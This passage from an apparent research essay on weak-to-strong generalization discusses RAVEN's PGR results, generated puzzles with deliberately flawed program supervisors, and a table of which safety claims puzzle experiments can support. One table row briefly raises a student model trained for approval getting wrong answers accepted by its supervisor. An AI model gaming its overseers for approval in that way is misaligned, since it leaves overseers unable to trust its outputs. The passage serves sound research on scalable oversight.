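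Jeon and colleagues report a 55% relative improvement over simply averaging the supervisors on these three tasks. Average PGR rose from about 0.10 to 0.16, so even RAVEN left more than four-fifths of the gap unrecovered.

Unfamiliar data did less damage in some text experiments. When a supervisor trained to recognize helpful replies had to judge whether replies were harmless, ordinary training gave a PGR of 0.22, compared with 0.23 for a supervisor trained on harmlessness. But the student of the helpfulness-trained supervisor had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the damage.

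A generator can create the same problem in a controlled way. The experimenter could train supervisors on puzzles in which people make simple accusations, then have them label puzzles whose statements use "if" and "otherwise". The supervisors in RAVEN's main experiments differ only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human experts. Using limited programs as supervisors, each of which misinterprets a different kind of statement, would give more variety, and the experimenter would know exactly how the supervisors differ.

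### Which claims puzzles can support

| Claim | What puzzles can contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One training method brings out more ability than another | A comparison on many problem families, with the same models and labels | The same comparison with labels from people |
| A certain kind of error defeats a method | A comparison with random errors at the same rate | Evidence that people make that kind of error |
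| A method survives training for approval | The share of wrong answers the supervisor accepts over time | A student that is good at predicting people |
| Weak human supervision will make a superhuman model honest | Very little | Human supervisors, and a better judge of honesty than they are |

Failures on puzzles are more informative than successes. If a method can't train a student to outperform a supervisor that never carries when adding, anyone who wants to use it for judgements about safety needs a good reason to think that human errors will be easier to overcome. Success on the same puzzle shows only that the method can overcome one simple mistake, in a task where the student probably already knew the right rule.

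The comparison with people could be small. At a minute per puzzle, labeling 2,000 puzzles would take about 33 hours of work. The experimenter could train one group of student models on those labels and another on a small model's labels for the same puzzles, then check whether the same methods work best in both groups. If they do, experiments with small models would become a better guide to human supervision, at least on puzzles.

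Tasks without clear answers need a different source of ground truth. EleutherAI argues that even if a model generalizes as its overseers hope, they have to verify this with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Experts can sometimes do this by judging a model that non-experts supervised. But expert judgement is also unreliable on the tasks that most concern Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers couldn't measure how training on easier tasks carries over to these, so they would have to predict it.

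Researchers can use generated problems to practise predicting how a model will generalize. Before testing a new problem family, they could predict the PGR from the supervisor's error pattern, the student's zero-shot score and the size gap between the models, then compute the actual PGR. As long as these predictions often fail, researchers have little basis for predicting generalization on problems whose answers nobody can compute.
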